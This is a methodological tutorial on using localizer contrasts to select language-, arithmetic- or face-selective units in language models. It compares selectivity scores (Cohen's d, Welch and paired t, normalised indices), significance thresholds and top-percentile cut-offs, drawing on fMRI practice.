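# Selectivity statistics and held-out validation for choosing network units with localizer contrasts

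## How a localizer contrast picks out units in a network

A localizer contrast finds the units in a neural network that respond more strongly to one kind of input than to another. A researcher runs the network on two sets of stimuli, such as English sentences and strings of made-up words, records the activity of its units, and selects those whose activity differs most between the two sets. Neuroscientists developed the procedure for brain scans. In *The LLM Language Network*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2024) applied it to large language models (LLMs), the kind of network behind chatbots, and reported language-selective units in all 18 models they examined. Other groups have since used much the same procedure to look for units involved in processing grammar, arithmetic or other people's beliefs.

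### Units, activations and pooling

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers). It passes these vectors through a stack of layers called transformer blocks. Each block updates every token's vector using information from earlier tokens. The numbers in these vectors are called activations. They depend on the input, while the network's weights stay fixed after training.

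A unit is one coordinate of the activation vector at a given place in the network. In LLaMA-3-8B, an open model from Meta with 8 billion parameters, each block outputs 4,096 numbers per token. Unit 7 of block 10 is the seventh number in block 10's output for any text. Units are not fully independent, because each block adds its contribution to the vector it receives. Unit 7 of block 10 usually passes on much of its value to unit 7 of block 11, but the two count as separate candidates. Researchers can also search for units inside the blocks. In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2026) ran their main search over block outputs and then a finer one over the attention and feed-forward modules.

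Each unit has one value per token, but the comparison needs one value per stimulus, so the token values are reduced to one by pooling. Last-token pooling keeps only the value at the final token, which in a left-to-right model is the only position that can draw on the whole stimulus. Mean pooling averages over all the tokens. AlKhamissi and colleagues used last-token pooling for their language localizer and mean pooling for their other two localizers, which target reasoning and social inference. The choice can change which units rank highest. A unit that is active on every noun but quiet at the end of the sentence would rank high under mean pooling and low under last-token pooling. A unit whose activity builds up over the sentence would rank higher under last-token pooling, though its value would then also depend on which token comes last.

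### Where localizers come from

Brain imaging researchers use localizers because the coordinates of a functional region vary from person to person. *Divide and conquer* (Saxe, Brett and Kanwisher, 2006) compares these regions to the Gulf Stream, which shifts north and south by as much as a hundred kilometres, so an oceanographer has to find the current before sampling it. Primary visual cortex, for instance, lies along the same fold in everyone, but its coordinates differ between people even after software aligns their brains to a standard template. Averaging many people's scans at one coordinate therefore mixes tissue from the region with its neighbours, and the region looks less specialized than it is.

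The remedy is to define the region separately in each person by what it does. The researcher contrasts two conditions in a short scan, marks the voxels (small cubes of brain tissue) that respond more to the condition of interest, and uses later scans to test hypotheses about those voxels. Vision researchers had worked this way for years before Fedorenko, Hsieh and colleagues (2010) built a localizer for language in *New Method for fMRI Investigations of Language*. They scanned 37 people in three experiments and contrasted sentences with lists of pronounceable non-words. Fifteen to twenty minutes of scanning was enough to find language-sensitive regions in one person, and these regions were more selective than those from a standard group analysis of the same data.

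The reason for using localizers is even stronger for networks than for brains. Two people's brains have the same folds in roughly the same places, but unit 7 of block 10 in one model has no counterpart in another model, which may have a different number of blocks and vectors of a different length. Matching units by function is one of the few ways to compare such models, and AlKhamissi and colleagues give comparability across models as an advantage of the approach.

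Measurement also differs, because a voxel pools many neurons and the scanner adds noise. A network's activations can be read individually, and the same input gives practically the same values each time. Variation in a unit's response to sentences therefore comes from differences among the sentences.

### The language localizer, step by step

AlKhamissi and colleagues took their stimuli from the neuroscience work: 240 sentences of twelve words and 240 strings of twelve non-words. A person in the scanner typically sees 96 of each. Because a model splits many words into several tokens, the researchers cut every stimulus to at most twelve tokens so that the two conditions had similar lengths. This removes the end of many stimuli of both kinds, so the language localizer, which uses activations at the last token, often takes them from partway through a sentence. Non-words probably also split into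 more tokens than common words do, in which case a truncated string contains fewer non-words than a truncated sentence contains words.

The model then processes each stimulus, and the researcher records the activations at the output of every transformer block. LLaMA-3-8B has 32 blocks with 4,096 outputs each, for a total of 131,072 units. After pooling, each unit has 480 values, 240 from sentences and 240 from non-word strings, which makes about 63 million values across all units.

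AlKhamissi and colleagues scored each unit with a Welch t-test, a standard test that compares the difference between two averages with the spread of the values around them. A unit that averages 2.0 on sentences and 0.5 on non-words scores high if its values stay close to those averages, and low if they scatter widely. The test compares the magnitudes of the activations. Kryvosheieva and colleagues, who follow the same approach, state explicitly that they take the absolute value of each activation before the test. A unit with activations near −6 for sentences and near −1 for non-words therefore counts as responding more strongly to sentences, although its raw value is lower for them.

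The last step ranks all 131,072 units by score and keeps the top 1%, which is 1,310 units in this model. AlKhamissi and colleagues call that set the model's "language network". Only positive scores qualify, so units that prefer non-words are excluded. The ranking covers the whole model, so one block may supply many of the selected units and another almost none. Earlier studies that compared models with the brain had usually picked a single layer instead.

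Because the procedure selects a fixed share of units, it returns 1,310 units from this architecture whatever the stimuli and however weak the contrast. The code that AlKhamissi and colleagues released has an option for running the localizer on an untrained copy of a model, which would also yield a full set. Finding a set of units this way is therefore no evidence of specialization.

The same steps also apply outside language. For reasoning, AlKhamissi and colleagues contrasted 100 hard arithmetic problems with 100 easy ones. For social inference, they contrasted ten stories about a person who holds a false belief with ten about an outdated photograph, map or sign. Within language, Kryvosheieva and colleagues contrasted grammatical sentences with minimally different ungrammatical ones for each of 67 points of English grammar.

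### What the control stimuli decide

The control stimuli determine what a localizer result means, because a contrast can only pick up properties in which target and control differ. Whatever they share should cancel out. Fedorenko and colleagues prepared four conditions that remove parts of language in stages: sentences, word lists made by scrambling the sentences, "jabberwocky" sentences made by replacing the content words with non-words, and non-word lists made by scrambling the jabberwocky.

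| Condition | Sample item | Word meanings | Sentence structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences | THE DOG CHASED THE CAT ALL DAY LONG | yes | yes |
| Word lists | BECKY STOP HE THE LEAVES BED LIVE MAXIME'S | yes | no |
| Jabberwocky | THE GOU TWUPED THE VAG ALL LUS RALL | no | yes |
| Non-word lists | BOKER DESH HE THE DRILES LER CICE FRISTY'S | no | no |

Subtracting responses to non-word lists from responses to sentences cancels most of the response to letters and sounds, and leaves the response to word meaning and sentence structure. Subtracting responses to word lists instead would also cancel the response to individual word meanings, leaving the response to structure and the meaning that depends on it. "Selective for language" therefore refers to the result of a particular subtraction, and may describe different units in two studies that use different controls.

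The grading is not clean, because the non-word lists contain real function words such as "the" and "he", and a scrambled sentence can contain a phrase like "the leaves" by accident. *Linguistic inputs must be syntactically parsable to fully engage the language network*, a later brain-imaging study, has a finer series of conditions that also includes nonsense sentences and sentences in reverse order.

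Fedorenko and colleagues chose the broad contrast between sentences and non-words because narrower ones, such as word lists against non-word lists, gave much weaker activations that varied a good deal from person to person. Still broader contrasts, such as reading against staring at a cross, give strong activations but probably take in regions that have nothing to do with language. The researchers also considered whether sentences might draw more attention because they are more interesting than non-words. In one experiment, participants judged whether a probe word had appeared in the string they had just read, and were right 98.4% of the time after sentences and 85.5% after non-words. The non-words demanded more effort, so extra attention is unlikely to explain the stronger response to sentences.

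Localizer contrasts have additional confounds in language models. Strings of non-words contain many rare token combinations and are nearly unpredictable, so a unit that tracks predictability could pass a sentences-against-non-words contrast without being specific to language. AlKhamissi and colleagues found that their selected units responded more strongly to sentences than to arithmetic equations, C++ code or random characters. Code is fairly predictable, so this result is some evidence against the predictability explanation, but it does not rule it out.

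Image contrasts have the same structure. *Location and spatial profile of category-specific regions in human extrastriate cortex* (2006) reports a scanning experiment with several localizers, including faces against objects and objects against scrambled objects. Scrambling an image keeps much of its colour and local texture but destroys the object. A brain region or network unit that responds to any coherent shape will therefore prefer intact faces to scrambled ones, so testing whether it prefers faces in particular requires a control set of other intact objects. Even with a well-chosen control, a contrast does not fully establish what a region responds to. Saxe and colleagues describe three neighbouring brain regions that researchers define by different contrasts: bodies against objects, moving against stationary stimuli, and objects against textures. All three respond robustly to still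 photographs of bodies.

### Ablation

Unlike the steps so far, which only observe activations, ablation changes them. The researcher overwrites the activations of chosen units while the model runs, usually with zero or with the unit's average over some dataset, and measures how much performance drops. To see whether the choice of units matters, the researcher also ablates an equal number of random units. AlKhamissi and colleagues drew these from outside the selected set, three times per model, and averaged the results. When they ablated 1% of units in the LLaMA model they tested, it continued "The quick brown fox" with garbled text if the units were language-selective and with "jumps over the lazy dog" if they were random.

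Performance can drop after ablation even if the ablated units had no special role. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025) point out in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* that activations are seldom zero in normal operation. Setting them to zero can put the model in a state that never occurred in training, and it may fail for that reason alone. Replacing activations with their mean is gentler but can cause the same problem. They add that ablation tests only whether units are necessary, not whether they are sufficient for the task or whether the selection included all the units that matter.

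### Three claims about the selected units

Studies that use localizers tend to move between three claims, sometimes within a paragraph. Each can be true while the others are false.

One claim about the selected units is that they respond more to sentences than to non-words. The scores used to choose the units cannot be evidence for this, because the researcher picked the units with the highest of 131,072 scores, and some of those will be high by luck. Treating them as evidence is called circular analysis. To test the claim, the researcher must instead record the same units on stimuli that were not used in the selection. AlKhamissi and colleagues did this with separate sentences and non-word strings, plus word lists and jabberwocky, and found a response pattern similar to that of the human language regions.

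A separate claim is that the localizer will select the same units again when it is run with new stimuli. Selective responses do not guarantee this. If several thousand units prefer sentences to about the same degree, any 1,310 of them will still prefer sentences when the stimuli change, but a second run may well select a different 1,310. The test is to run the localizer on two stimulus sets with no items in common and count the units selected both times. The claim matters when someone refers to *the* language units of a model or compares the units for one ability with those for another.

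Showing that the network needs the units requires ablating them and comparing the effect with that of ablating other units, usually random ones. *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (2025), which covers 11 language models and 5 vision-language models, adds a comparison with the units that were least active during the task. The claim should also specify what the units are needed for. All input to a language model is language, as AlKhamissi and colleagues acknowledge, so a model without its language units fails at any task put to it in words. Its failure at arithmetic after such an ablation is therefore little evidence that the units are needed for arithmetic in particular.

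For each of 67 points of grammar, Kryvosheieva and colleagues measured how consistently the localizer picked the same units and how much ablating those units hurt performance. They found no significant relationship between the two.

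## Scoring a unit: t-statistics, effect sizes and selectivity indices

To rank a network's units, a researcher first reduces each unit's values, 480 in the language localizer, to a single score. At least six methods are common, and they can rank the same units very differently.

In the formulas below, A is the unit's mean response to the target stimuli and B is its mean response to the control stimuli. The corresponding standard deviations, s₁ and s₂, measure how far a typical response lies from its mean. Both conditions have the same number of stimuli, n, as in most published localizers.

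| Score | Formula | Grows with n? |
|---|---|---|
| Raw mean difference | A − B | no |
| Cohen's d | (A − B) / s, where s = √((s₁² + s₂²) / 2) | no |
| d-prime (d′) | usually the same as d | no |
| Welch t | (A − B) / √(s₁²/n + s₂²/n) | yes, with √n |
| Paired t | mean of the pair differences / (their standard deviation / √n) | yes, with √n |
| Normalised index | (A − B) / (A + B) | no |

The raw difference is in the unit's own scale. Cohen's d divides it by the pooled standard deviation s, so a d of 0.5 means the two averages are half a standard deviation apart. In signal detection theory, d′ measures how well an observer can tell a signal from noise. For two sets of activations, it is normally the same ratio as d.

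Lakens (2013), in *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science*, recommends making d more intuitive by converting it to the probability that a random member of one group scores higher than a random member of the other. If the values follow bell curves, a random sentence produces a higher activation than a random non-word string 56% of the time when d is 0.2 and 64% of the time when d is 0.5. Psychologists conventionally call these effects small and medium, but Lakens warns that the labels are arbitrary and recommends comparing an effect with others in the same literature.

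### Why t and d rank units identically

The Welch t divides the same difference by its standard error, which measures how much the difference would vary if the researcher drew new stimuli. With n stimuli in each condition, the standard error is

√(s₁²/n + s₂²/n) = √(2s²/n) = s·√(2/n)

and therefore

t = (A − B) / (s·√(2/n)) = d·√(n/2).

In the language localizer n is 240 for every unit, so t is always d multiplied by √120, or about 10.95. Multiplying every score by the same number leaves the order unchanged. A researcher who replaced t with d would select exactly the same 1,310 units in LLaMA-3-8B. (If the two conditions had different numbers of stimuli, the orders could differ slightly, because the Welch formula and the pooled standard deviation would then weight the two variances differently.)

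Choosing between standardised and raw differences does affect the ranking. Multiplying all of a unit's activations by a hundred also multiplies its raw difference by a hundred, but leaves d and t unchanged. Networks do contain units with very large activations. Kryvosheieva and colleagues mention outliers with unusually high activation magnitude or variance as a possible nuisance in their own localizer, and such units could easily fill the top of a ranking by raw difference. Raw differences are still useful because later blocks receive the activations themselves. A unit that shifts by a very steady 0.01 between conditions can have a huge d but contribute almost nothing to the computation. Standardised scores measure how reliably a unit separates the conditions, not how much that separation changes what the rest of the network receives.

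The equivalence of t and d breaks down when someone compares thresholds across studies, because n then varies. The localizers of AlKhamissi and colleagues use three different numbers of stimuli:

| Localizer | Stimuli per condition | t when d = 0.2 | d needed for p = 0.05 (two-sided) |
|---|---|---|---|
| False-belief against false-photograph stories | 10 | 0.45 | 0.94 |
| Hard against easy arithmetic | 100 | 1.41 | 0.28 |
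| Sentences against non-words | 240 | 2.19 | 0.18 |

A unit with a d of 0.2 passes the conventional threshold in the language localizer but falls far short of it in the story localizer. We should therefore expect fewer "significant" units for social inference than for language, even if the network separated both contrasts equally well. The same caution applies to *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, which also uses ten stories of each kind.

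Reporting d solves the problem of scale, but d is still noisy when there are few stimuli. For a unit with no real preference, the standard deviation of d across stimulus sets is roughly √(2/n), which is 0.09 with 240 stimuli and 0.45 with 10. In a network with more than a hundred thousand units, many will therefore reach a d of 0.9 on ten stories by chance. AlKhamissi and colleagues found that their theory-of-mind units were spread more widely across layers than their language or arithmetic units, and suggested that the small number of stories might be the reason. That seems plausible given these figures, since noise in the scores would scatter the selected units across layers.

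Lakens also describes Hedges' g, a correction for small samples that multiplies d by 1 − 3/(4(n₁ + n₂) − 9). This lowers d by about 4% with ten stimuli per condition and by less than 0.2% with 240. The correction is worth applying when comparing studies, but it cannot change the ranking of units within a study because the factor is the same for every unit.

### Matched pairs

Some localizers use paired stimuli. In the study by Kryvosheieva and colleagues, each grammatical sentence is paired with an ungrammatical one that differs from it minimally. A paired t-test compares the average within-pair difference in a unit's response with the spread of those differences. This removes the effect of whatever the two sentences share, such as their topic and most of their words.

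How much this matters depends on the correlation ρ between a unit's values for the two members of a pair. If sentences that produce high activations tend to have partners that also produce high activations, ρ is positive. The variance of the differences is

s(diff)² = s₁² + s₂² − 2ρ·s₁·s₂,

which becomes 2s²(1 − ρ) when both conditions have the same standard deviation s. Putting this into the formula for the paired t gives

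paired t = (A − B)·√n / (s·√(2(1 − ρ))) = unpaired t / √(1 − ρ).

A correlation of 0.5 makes the paired t 1.4 times as large as the unpaired t, and a correlation of 0.9 makes it 3.2 times as large. A negative correlation makes the paired t smaller than the unpaired t.

*How Many Participants Do We Have to Include in Properly Powered Experiments?* contains a small illustrative dataset that shows how much pairing can change t. Ten people recognise words after related and unrelated primes, with mean reaction times of 649 and 666 milliseconds. The standard deviations are 52.2 and 57.2, mainly because some people are faster than others, but the priming effects have a standard deviation of only 17.7. The same 17-millisecond difference gives a t of about 0.7 if the data are treated as two independent groups and 3.0 if they are treated as pairs. The standard deviations imply a correlation of about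 0.95 between the two conditions.

If every unit had the same ρ, pairing would raise all the scores by the same factor and leave the ranking unchanged. In practice ρ will differ between units. For example, one unit measured on 500 sentence pairs might have a d of 0.2 and a ρ of 0.95, while another might have a d of 0.4 and a ρ of zero. The second unit ranks higher by unpaired t-value (6.3 against 3.2), but the first ranks higher by paired t-value (14.1 against 6.3).

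Kryvosheieva and colleagues followed the language localizer's method and used the unpaired Welch test on their minimal pairs. This test is conservative for units with positive ρ, so it should not produce spurious selectivity. But it favours units that separate grammatical from ungrammatical sentences across the whole set over units whose responses change by a small, regular amount within each pair but differ widely from pair to pair. Units of the second kind might be just as important for grammar, but only a paired test would rank them near the top. The issue does not arise in the same way in the language localizer, because AlKhamissi and colleagues treated the sentences and non-word strings as two independent sets.

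Pairing also complicates comparisons of effect sizes. Dividing the mean difference by the standard deviation of the differences gives d_z, which equals the paired t divided by √n. In the reaction-time data, d_z is 0.96, while the ordinary d is 0.31. *Is "sky" bluer than "grass" is green?*, a study of associations between words and colours, reports both d_z and, where the earlier literature allows, a version standardised by the average condition spread, because the two are on different scales. If a localizer study reports only "d" for matched stimuli, readers can't tell which version it means.

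### The normalised index and negative activations

Neuroscientists often score a neuron with the index (A − B)/(A + B), where A is its firing rate to the target and B its firing rate to the control. Because firing rates cannot fall below zero, the index runs from −1 for a neuron that fires only to the control to +1 for one that fires only to the target. A neuron that fires three times as much to the target as to the control gets 0.5 whatever its overall rate.

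Activations at the output of a transformer block can be negative, and this breaks the index. A unit with a mean of 0.5 on the target and −0.4 on the control scores 9, far outside the supposed range. Means of 0.3 and −0.3 make the denominator zero. With means of −1 and −3, the index is −0.5 even though the unit's value is higher on the target. The size of the score in such cases depends mostly on how close A + B is to zero.

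This problem also arises in brain recordings, where baseline subtraction or measurement noise can produce values near or below zero. *Cooperative thalamocortical circuit mechanism for sensory prediction errors* displays index values beyond ±1 as exactly 1 or −1. For its noisier recordings, it adds a second index, the mean difference divided by the pooled standard deviation, which is effectively Cohen's d. *Distinct sensorimotor encoding in tuft dendrites and somata* discards index values when the summed activity is below 0.1 or the 95% confidence interval is wider than 0.66. *Low and high frequency intracranial neural signals match* uses a related ratio for face selectivity and averages responses across recording contacts before dividing, to keep the index between 0 and 1.

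Clipping the selectivity index works poorly for a localizer because it would tie many unrelated units at the maximum score. Discarding units with small denominators is better, but it removes candidates for reasons unrelated to selectivity. Even when small denominators are not a problem, the index ignores variance. A unit with a mean activation of 2 for sentences and 1 for non-word strings scores 0.33 whether it separates every sentence from every non-word string or barely separates them.

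The term "selectivity index" refers to different formulas in different papers. In *The Interaction of Cue Type and Its Associated Behavioral Response* it means Cohen's d summed over successive moments of a trial. AlKhamissi and colleagues compute a "language selectivity index" for a whole layer by summing 1 − p over the units that pass a corrected significance threshold of 0.05, then dividing by the number of units in the layer. Each passing unit adds between 0.95 and 1 to the sum, so the index is close to the share of units that pass, and it would rise with more stimuli.

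### Taking absolute activations

AlKhamissi et al. and Kryvosheieva et al. both run Welch tests on the absolute values of unit activations. Taking absolute values keeps the normalised index within its range, but it also changes which units count as selective under every other score.

Units whose values are always negative can qualify if those values are further from zero for sentences than for non-words. A unit at −1 for sentences and −6 for non-words does not qualify, even though its raw value is higher for sentences.

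Scores based on absolute values are less intuitive for units that change sign. A unit with values close to +2 on every sentence and close to −2 on every non-word string separates the two conditions perfectly, and its raw t would be very large. But its absolute values are about 2 in both conditions, so its score after taking magnitudes is near zero. A unit can also score highly only because its values vary more among sentences than among non-words. If its values centre on zero in both conditions, with a standard deviation of 2 for sentences and 1 for non-words, the raw difference in means is zero. The average magnitudes are 1.6 and 0.8, which gives a d of 0.84 and, with 240 stimuli, a t of 9.2.

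Whether to use magnitudes depends on what the researcher wants from the score. The sign of a coordinate has no fixed meaning in a transformer, because later weights can turn a negative activation into a positive contribution. Magnitude also suits ablation to zero, because it equals the distance the ablation moves the activation. For ablation to the mean, the relevant distance is from the mean, so the case for measuring from zero is weaker. A researcher who only wants to know which units separate the conditions could instead compute t-values on the raw activations and rank units by the absolute value. That ranking would include the sign-changing unit, along with units whose magnitude is larger for non-words.

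### Four units, six rankings

The four invented units below show how much the ranking can depend on these choices. Each responds to 240 stimuli per condition, arranged in matched pairs so that the paired test also applies.

| Unit | Target mean | Control mean | Standard deviations | ρ | Description |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide | 32.0 | 30.0 | 10 and 10 | 0.9 | large difference, large variance |
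| Steady | 1.1 | 1.0 | 0.2 and 0.2 | 0 | small, regular difference |
| Outlier | 1.0 | 0.5 | 3.13 and 0.15 | 0 | six sentences near 20.5, the rest near 0.5 |
| Negative | −4.0 | −3.0 | 1 and 1 | 0 | negative in both conditions, larger magnitude on target |

Each cell of the next table gives the score, followed by the unit's rank.

| Score | Wide | Steady | Outlier | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
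| Raw difference | 2.0 (1st) | 0.1 (3rd) | 0.5 (2nd) | −1.0 (4th) |
| Cohen's d or d′ | 0.20 (3rd) | 0.50 (1st) | 0.23 (2nd) | −1.00 (4th) |
| Welch t | 2.19 (3rd) | 5.48 (1st) | 2.47 (2nd) | −10.95 (4th) |
| Paired t | 6.93 (1st) | 5.48 (2nd) | 2.47 (3rd) | −10.95 (4th) |
| Normalised index | 0.03 (4th) | 0.05 (3rd) | 0.33 (1st) | 0.14 (2nd) |
| Welch t on absolute values | 2.19 (4th) | 5.48 (2nd) | 2.47 (3rd) | 10.95 (1st) |

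Every unit comes first under at least one score. Cohen's d and the Welch t necessarily agree. The wide unit comes first by raw difference because its values are large, falls to third when the difference is standardised, and is first again when pairing removes the variation shared within each pair. The negative unit moves from last to first when the researcher takes absolute values. Its normalised index is positive only because the numerator and denominator are both negative.

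The Welch t ranks the outlier unit above the wide unit, even though 234 of the outlier unit's 240 sentences produce the same activations as non-words. Still, t limits how much a few outliers can raise a unit's score, while the raw difference does not. Making the six outliers larger increases the difference between the means, but it increases the standard deviation in proportion. If k stimuli out of n account for the whole difference, t cannot rise much above √k, however extreme those stimuli are. Six outliers can produce a t of about 2.5 at most, and a unit would need about a hundred to reach 13.

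The intuitive interpretation of d is also misleading for the outlier unit. If the unit's values were normally distributed, its d of 0.23 would mean that a random sentence produces a higher value than a random non-word string 56% of the time. The true figure is 51%, because only six sentences stand out. Histograms of a few selected units would quickly reveal such cases.

### What a p-value means when the network has no noise

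Every t-statistic has a p-value, the probability of a t at least that extreme if there were no real difference. A network adds practically no measurement noise, so there is no uncertainty to test in the difference between a unit's two means on these particular 480 strings.

The uncertainty comes from the choice of strings. The researcher treats the 240 sentences and the non-words as samples from two much larger populations. The p-value is the probability of getting a difference at least this large by chance if the unit's mean were the same over both populations. Kryvosheieva and colleagues created such a situation for one of their controls. They relabelled half of a set of grammatical sentences as "ungrammatical" and ran the localizer on the result. The labels no longer marked a difference in grammar, so any high score came from which sentences happened to be in each group.

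Stimulus sets are rarely random samples. A computer generated the grammar benchmark that Kryvosheieva and colleagues used, and people wrote the stories for the theory-of-mind localizer to a common plan. Sentences built from one template resemble each other, so they carry less information than the same number of unrelated sentences. If groups of m stimuli have a correlation r within each group, the effective sample size is roughly n/(1 + (m − 1)r). For 240 sentences from 24 templates, with ten sentences each and a correlation of 0.5, the effective sample size is about 44. If the control condition has the same problem, the ordinary t-test would overstate t by a factor of more than two. The p-value also doesn't apply to sentences outside the population that the stimuli represent, such as much longer ones.

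Researchers can generate almost unlimited stimuli for a network, so statistical significance is a weak standard. A unit with a d of 0.02 responds almost identically to the two conditions, yet with 50,000 stimuli per condition its t exceeds 3. A localizer also computes a p-value for each of more than a hundred thousand units, so thousands will fall below 0.05 by chance unless the researcher corrects for multiple comparisons.

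### Counting stimuli or counting units

Researchers often want one statistic for all the units a localizer has selected, and must then decide what counts as an observation. AlKhamissi, Mehrer and colleagues (2026) report results that show how much this choice matters in *Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model*. Their model, Topo-Omni, processes video, sound and text. They made it by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-Omni-3B so that its units lie on a two-dimensional sheet and neighbouring units respond alike, as neighbouring patches of cortex do.

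To find face units, the researchers used video clips from a brain-scanning localizer. The clips show faces, bodies, scenes, objects or words on scrambled backgrounds. In the original experiment, people watched them while listening to unrelated audio such as stories, non-words or arithmetic problems. The researchers used some runs to select units that responded more to faces than to objects, then measured those units' responses on the remaining runs. They report a d′ of 0.36 for face selectivity and a paired t(338) of 27.4 for faces against all other categories.

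The number in brackets is the degrees of freedom, which in a paired test is one less than the number of pairs. Here there are 339 pairs, one for each selected unit: its average response to faces and its average response to the other categories. The test therefore shows that the preference for faces was very consistent across these units, but not how consistent it was across clips, because averaging removed the variation between clips.

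The same paper has comparable figures for other localizers. The last column below is t divided by the square root of the number of units, which gives d_z with units as the sample.

| Topo-Omni localizer | d′ | Paired t | Units | d_z across units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences against non-words | 1.39 | 28.1 | 622 | 1.13 |
| Arithmetic against stories | 0.54 | 34.9 | 586 | 1.44 |
| Faces against objects | 0.36 | 27.4 | 339 | 1.49 |
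| Scenes against objects | 0.21 | 13.3 | 353 | 0.71 |
| Bodies against objects | 0.21 | 26.4 | 309 | 1.50 |
| False belief against false photograph | 0.15 | 25.4 | 598 | 1.04 |

Ranking the model's specializations by t would give an order that has little to do with how strongly the units separate the stimuli, as measured by d′. The d′ for language is about nine times the d′ for false belief, but their t-values are nearly the same. Scenes and bodies have equal d′, but the t for bodies is twice as large. For speech, the researchers tested whether units responded less to "quilted" recordings, in which the speech is destroyed but the low-level sound remains. That test gave the most extreme t, −40.5 over 340 units, with a d′ of only −0.19.

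The results section gives the d′ values without a formula, so it is unclear whether they use the spread across clips or across units. If the spread is across units, the formula for pairs can reconcile the two face results. A d of 0.36 becomes a d_z of 1.49 when ρ is about 0.97, which would mean that units that responded strongly to faces also responded strongly to everything else. If the spread is across clips, d′ and t describe different samples and need not agree. Either way, t is large in good part because there are 339 units, which multiplies d_z by √339, or about 18.

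Statistical inference that treats units as the sample is hard to justify. The 339 units are all the units the researchers selected, not a random draw from a wider population of face units. They are also not independent, because they belong to one network, processed the same clips, and Topo-Omni's training rewarded similar responses in neighbouring units. By the formula given above for templates, an average correlation of 0.1 between units would reduce the 339 observations to an effective sample size of about ten.

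AlKhamissi and colleagues compare Topo-Omni's face units with the fusiform face area, a face-selective region of the human brain, and report a correlation of 0.88 between their response profiles across ten stimulus categories. Elsewhere they score individual units with a Welch test over stimuli, as in the language localizer. These statistics support different generalisations, and only a test over stimuli provides evidence about whether the units would prefer faces in new clips.

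To run such a test, the researcher averages the 339 units into one value per clip and compares the face clips with the object clips. If the averaged response had a d of 0.36, reaching a t of 2 would take about 60 clips in each category. Averaging might well raise d, because variation specific to single units would partly cancel. Fewer clips could then be enough, but the t of 27.4 does not show whether they would be.

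## From scores to a set: significance thresholds and top-percentile cut-offs

Once every unit has a score, the researcher needs a rule for which units to keep. A significance threshold keeps every unit whose score is too high to attribute to chance. The size of the set then depends on the data, and the set can be empty. A top-percentile cut-off keeps a fixed share of units, such as the highest-scoring 1%. This fixes the size of the set but not how selective its units are.

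### Significance thresholds

If no unit in LLaMA-3-8B had any real preference for sentences over non-words, testing each of its 131,072 units at a one-sided p of 0.05 would still select about 5% of them by chance, or 6,554 units. That is five times as many as a top-1% cut-off selects. The 6,554 is an average over possible stimulus sets. One set might produce far fewer false positives and another far more, because each block passes on much of what it receives and false positives therefore tend to occur in groups.

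The Bonferroni correction divides the acceptable error rate by the number of tests. With 131,072 units and an error rate of 0.05, each unit's p-value must be below 0.00000038, which requires a t of about 5.0, or a d of 0.46 with 240 stimuli per condition. The chance that the selected set contains any false positives is at most 5%, however correlated the units are. The required t depends only weakly on the number of units, rising from about 4.75 for Gemma-2B, which has 36,864 units, to 5.1 for LLaMA-2-13B, which has 204,800.

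The number of stimuli matters much more. In a network of 131,072 units, a unit needs a d of 0.72 to pass with 100 arithmetic problems per condition. With ten stories per condition, it needs a t of 7.4 and a d of 3.3, which few units are likely to reach. Even with 240 stimuli, the correction misses many selective units, since a unit with a true d of 0.3 would pass only about 4% of the time.

False discovery rate (FDR) control is more lenient. It limits the expected share of false positives among the selected units, so at a rate of 5% the researcher accepts about 50 false positives in a set of 1,000. The usual method, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, sorts all m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most 0.05 × k/m, and selects the units with the k smallest p-values. Papers often report an FDR-adjusted p-value, written q.

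Under this procedure, each unit's threshold depends on the results for all the others. If 1,310 units pass, the largest p among them can be at most 0.0005, which corresponds to a d of about 0.30. If half the network passes, the limit rises to 0.025 and a d of 0.18 is enough. A unit with a d of 0.2 could therefore pass in one model and fail in another on the same evidence. The guarantee also assumes that the tests are independent or positively correlated in a certain way. A version that allows any pattern of correlation divides the limit by about 12 for a network of this size.

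More units pass each of these thresholds as the number of stimuli grows, because t grows with √n. The table below shows roughly how many units pass in a hypothetical network of 131,072 units. The true values of d are normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 0.2, so half the units respond more strongly to sentences, though most only slightly.

| Stimuli per condition | Uncorrected p < 0.05 | FDR of 5% | Bonferroni | Top 1% |
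|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 22,000 | 7,000 | 200 | 1,310 |
| 240 | 32,000 | 21,000 | 2,500 | 1,310 |
| 1,000 | 47,000 | 42,000 | 18,000 | 1,310 |
| 10,000 | 59,000 | 58,000 | 48,000 | 1,310 |

The network is the same in every row. With unlimited stimuli, the counts at all three thresholds would approach 65,536, the number of units with any preference for sentences. A count of significant units is therefore hard to interpret without the number of stimuli, and adding stimuli does not narrow the set to strongly selective units.

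### Top-percentile cut-offs and where they come from

The top-1% rule selects 1,310 units in every row of the table, and it would do the same in a network with no selective units. In such a network, the cut-off would be a d of about 0.21 with 240 stimuli per condition and about 1.14 with ten stories per condition, so with ten stories every selected unit would appear to have a very large effect. In the invented network above, the cut-off with 240 stimuli is about 0.51, slightly stricter than Bonferroni. The lowest selected score is therefore more informative than the percentage, provided the reader also knows the number of stimuli.

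The code that AlKhamissi and colleagues released selects units by percentile by default. Its documented options let the user set a percentage, an exact number of units or a percentile range, but not a significance threshold.

Top-percentile cut-offs come from brain imaging, where researchers use localizers to define functional regions of interest (fROIs), sets of voxels chosen separately in each person. *An efficient multifunction fMRI localizer for high-level visual, auditory, and cognitive regions* explains that the number of voxels passing a fixed significance threshold varies considerably between people, so a standard method is to take the top 10% of voxels within a predefined area, or parcel, whether or not they are significant. If everyone has the same parcel, everyone's fROI is then the same size. In *Music and Language Syntax Interact in Broca's Area*, Kunert, Willems and colleagues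 (2015) took the 357 voxels with the highest t-values in the left inferior frontal gyrus, or 10% of the voxels there.

Equal sizes matter because a region that includes more weakly responding voxels will have a lower average response, even if its best voxels are just as selective. Analyses of the pattern across voxels are also sensitive to the number of voxels. In *Neural Patterns Reveal Lateral Occipital Complex Representation of Ensemble Mean Orientation*, a corrected significance threshold gave regions of different sizes, so the paper includes an analysis of the 100 most responsive voxels in each region.

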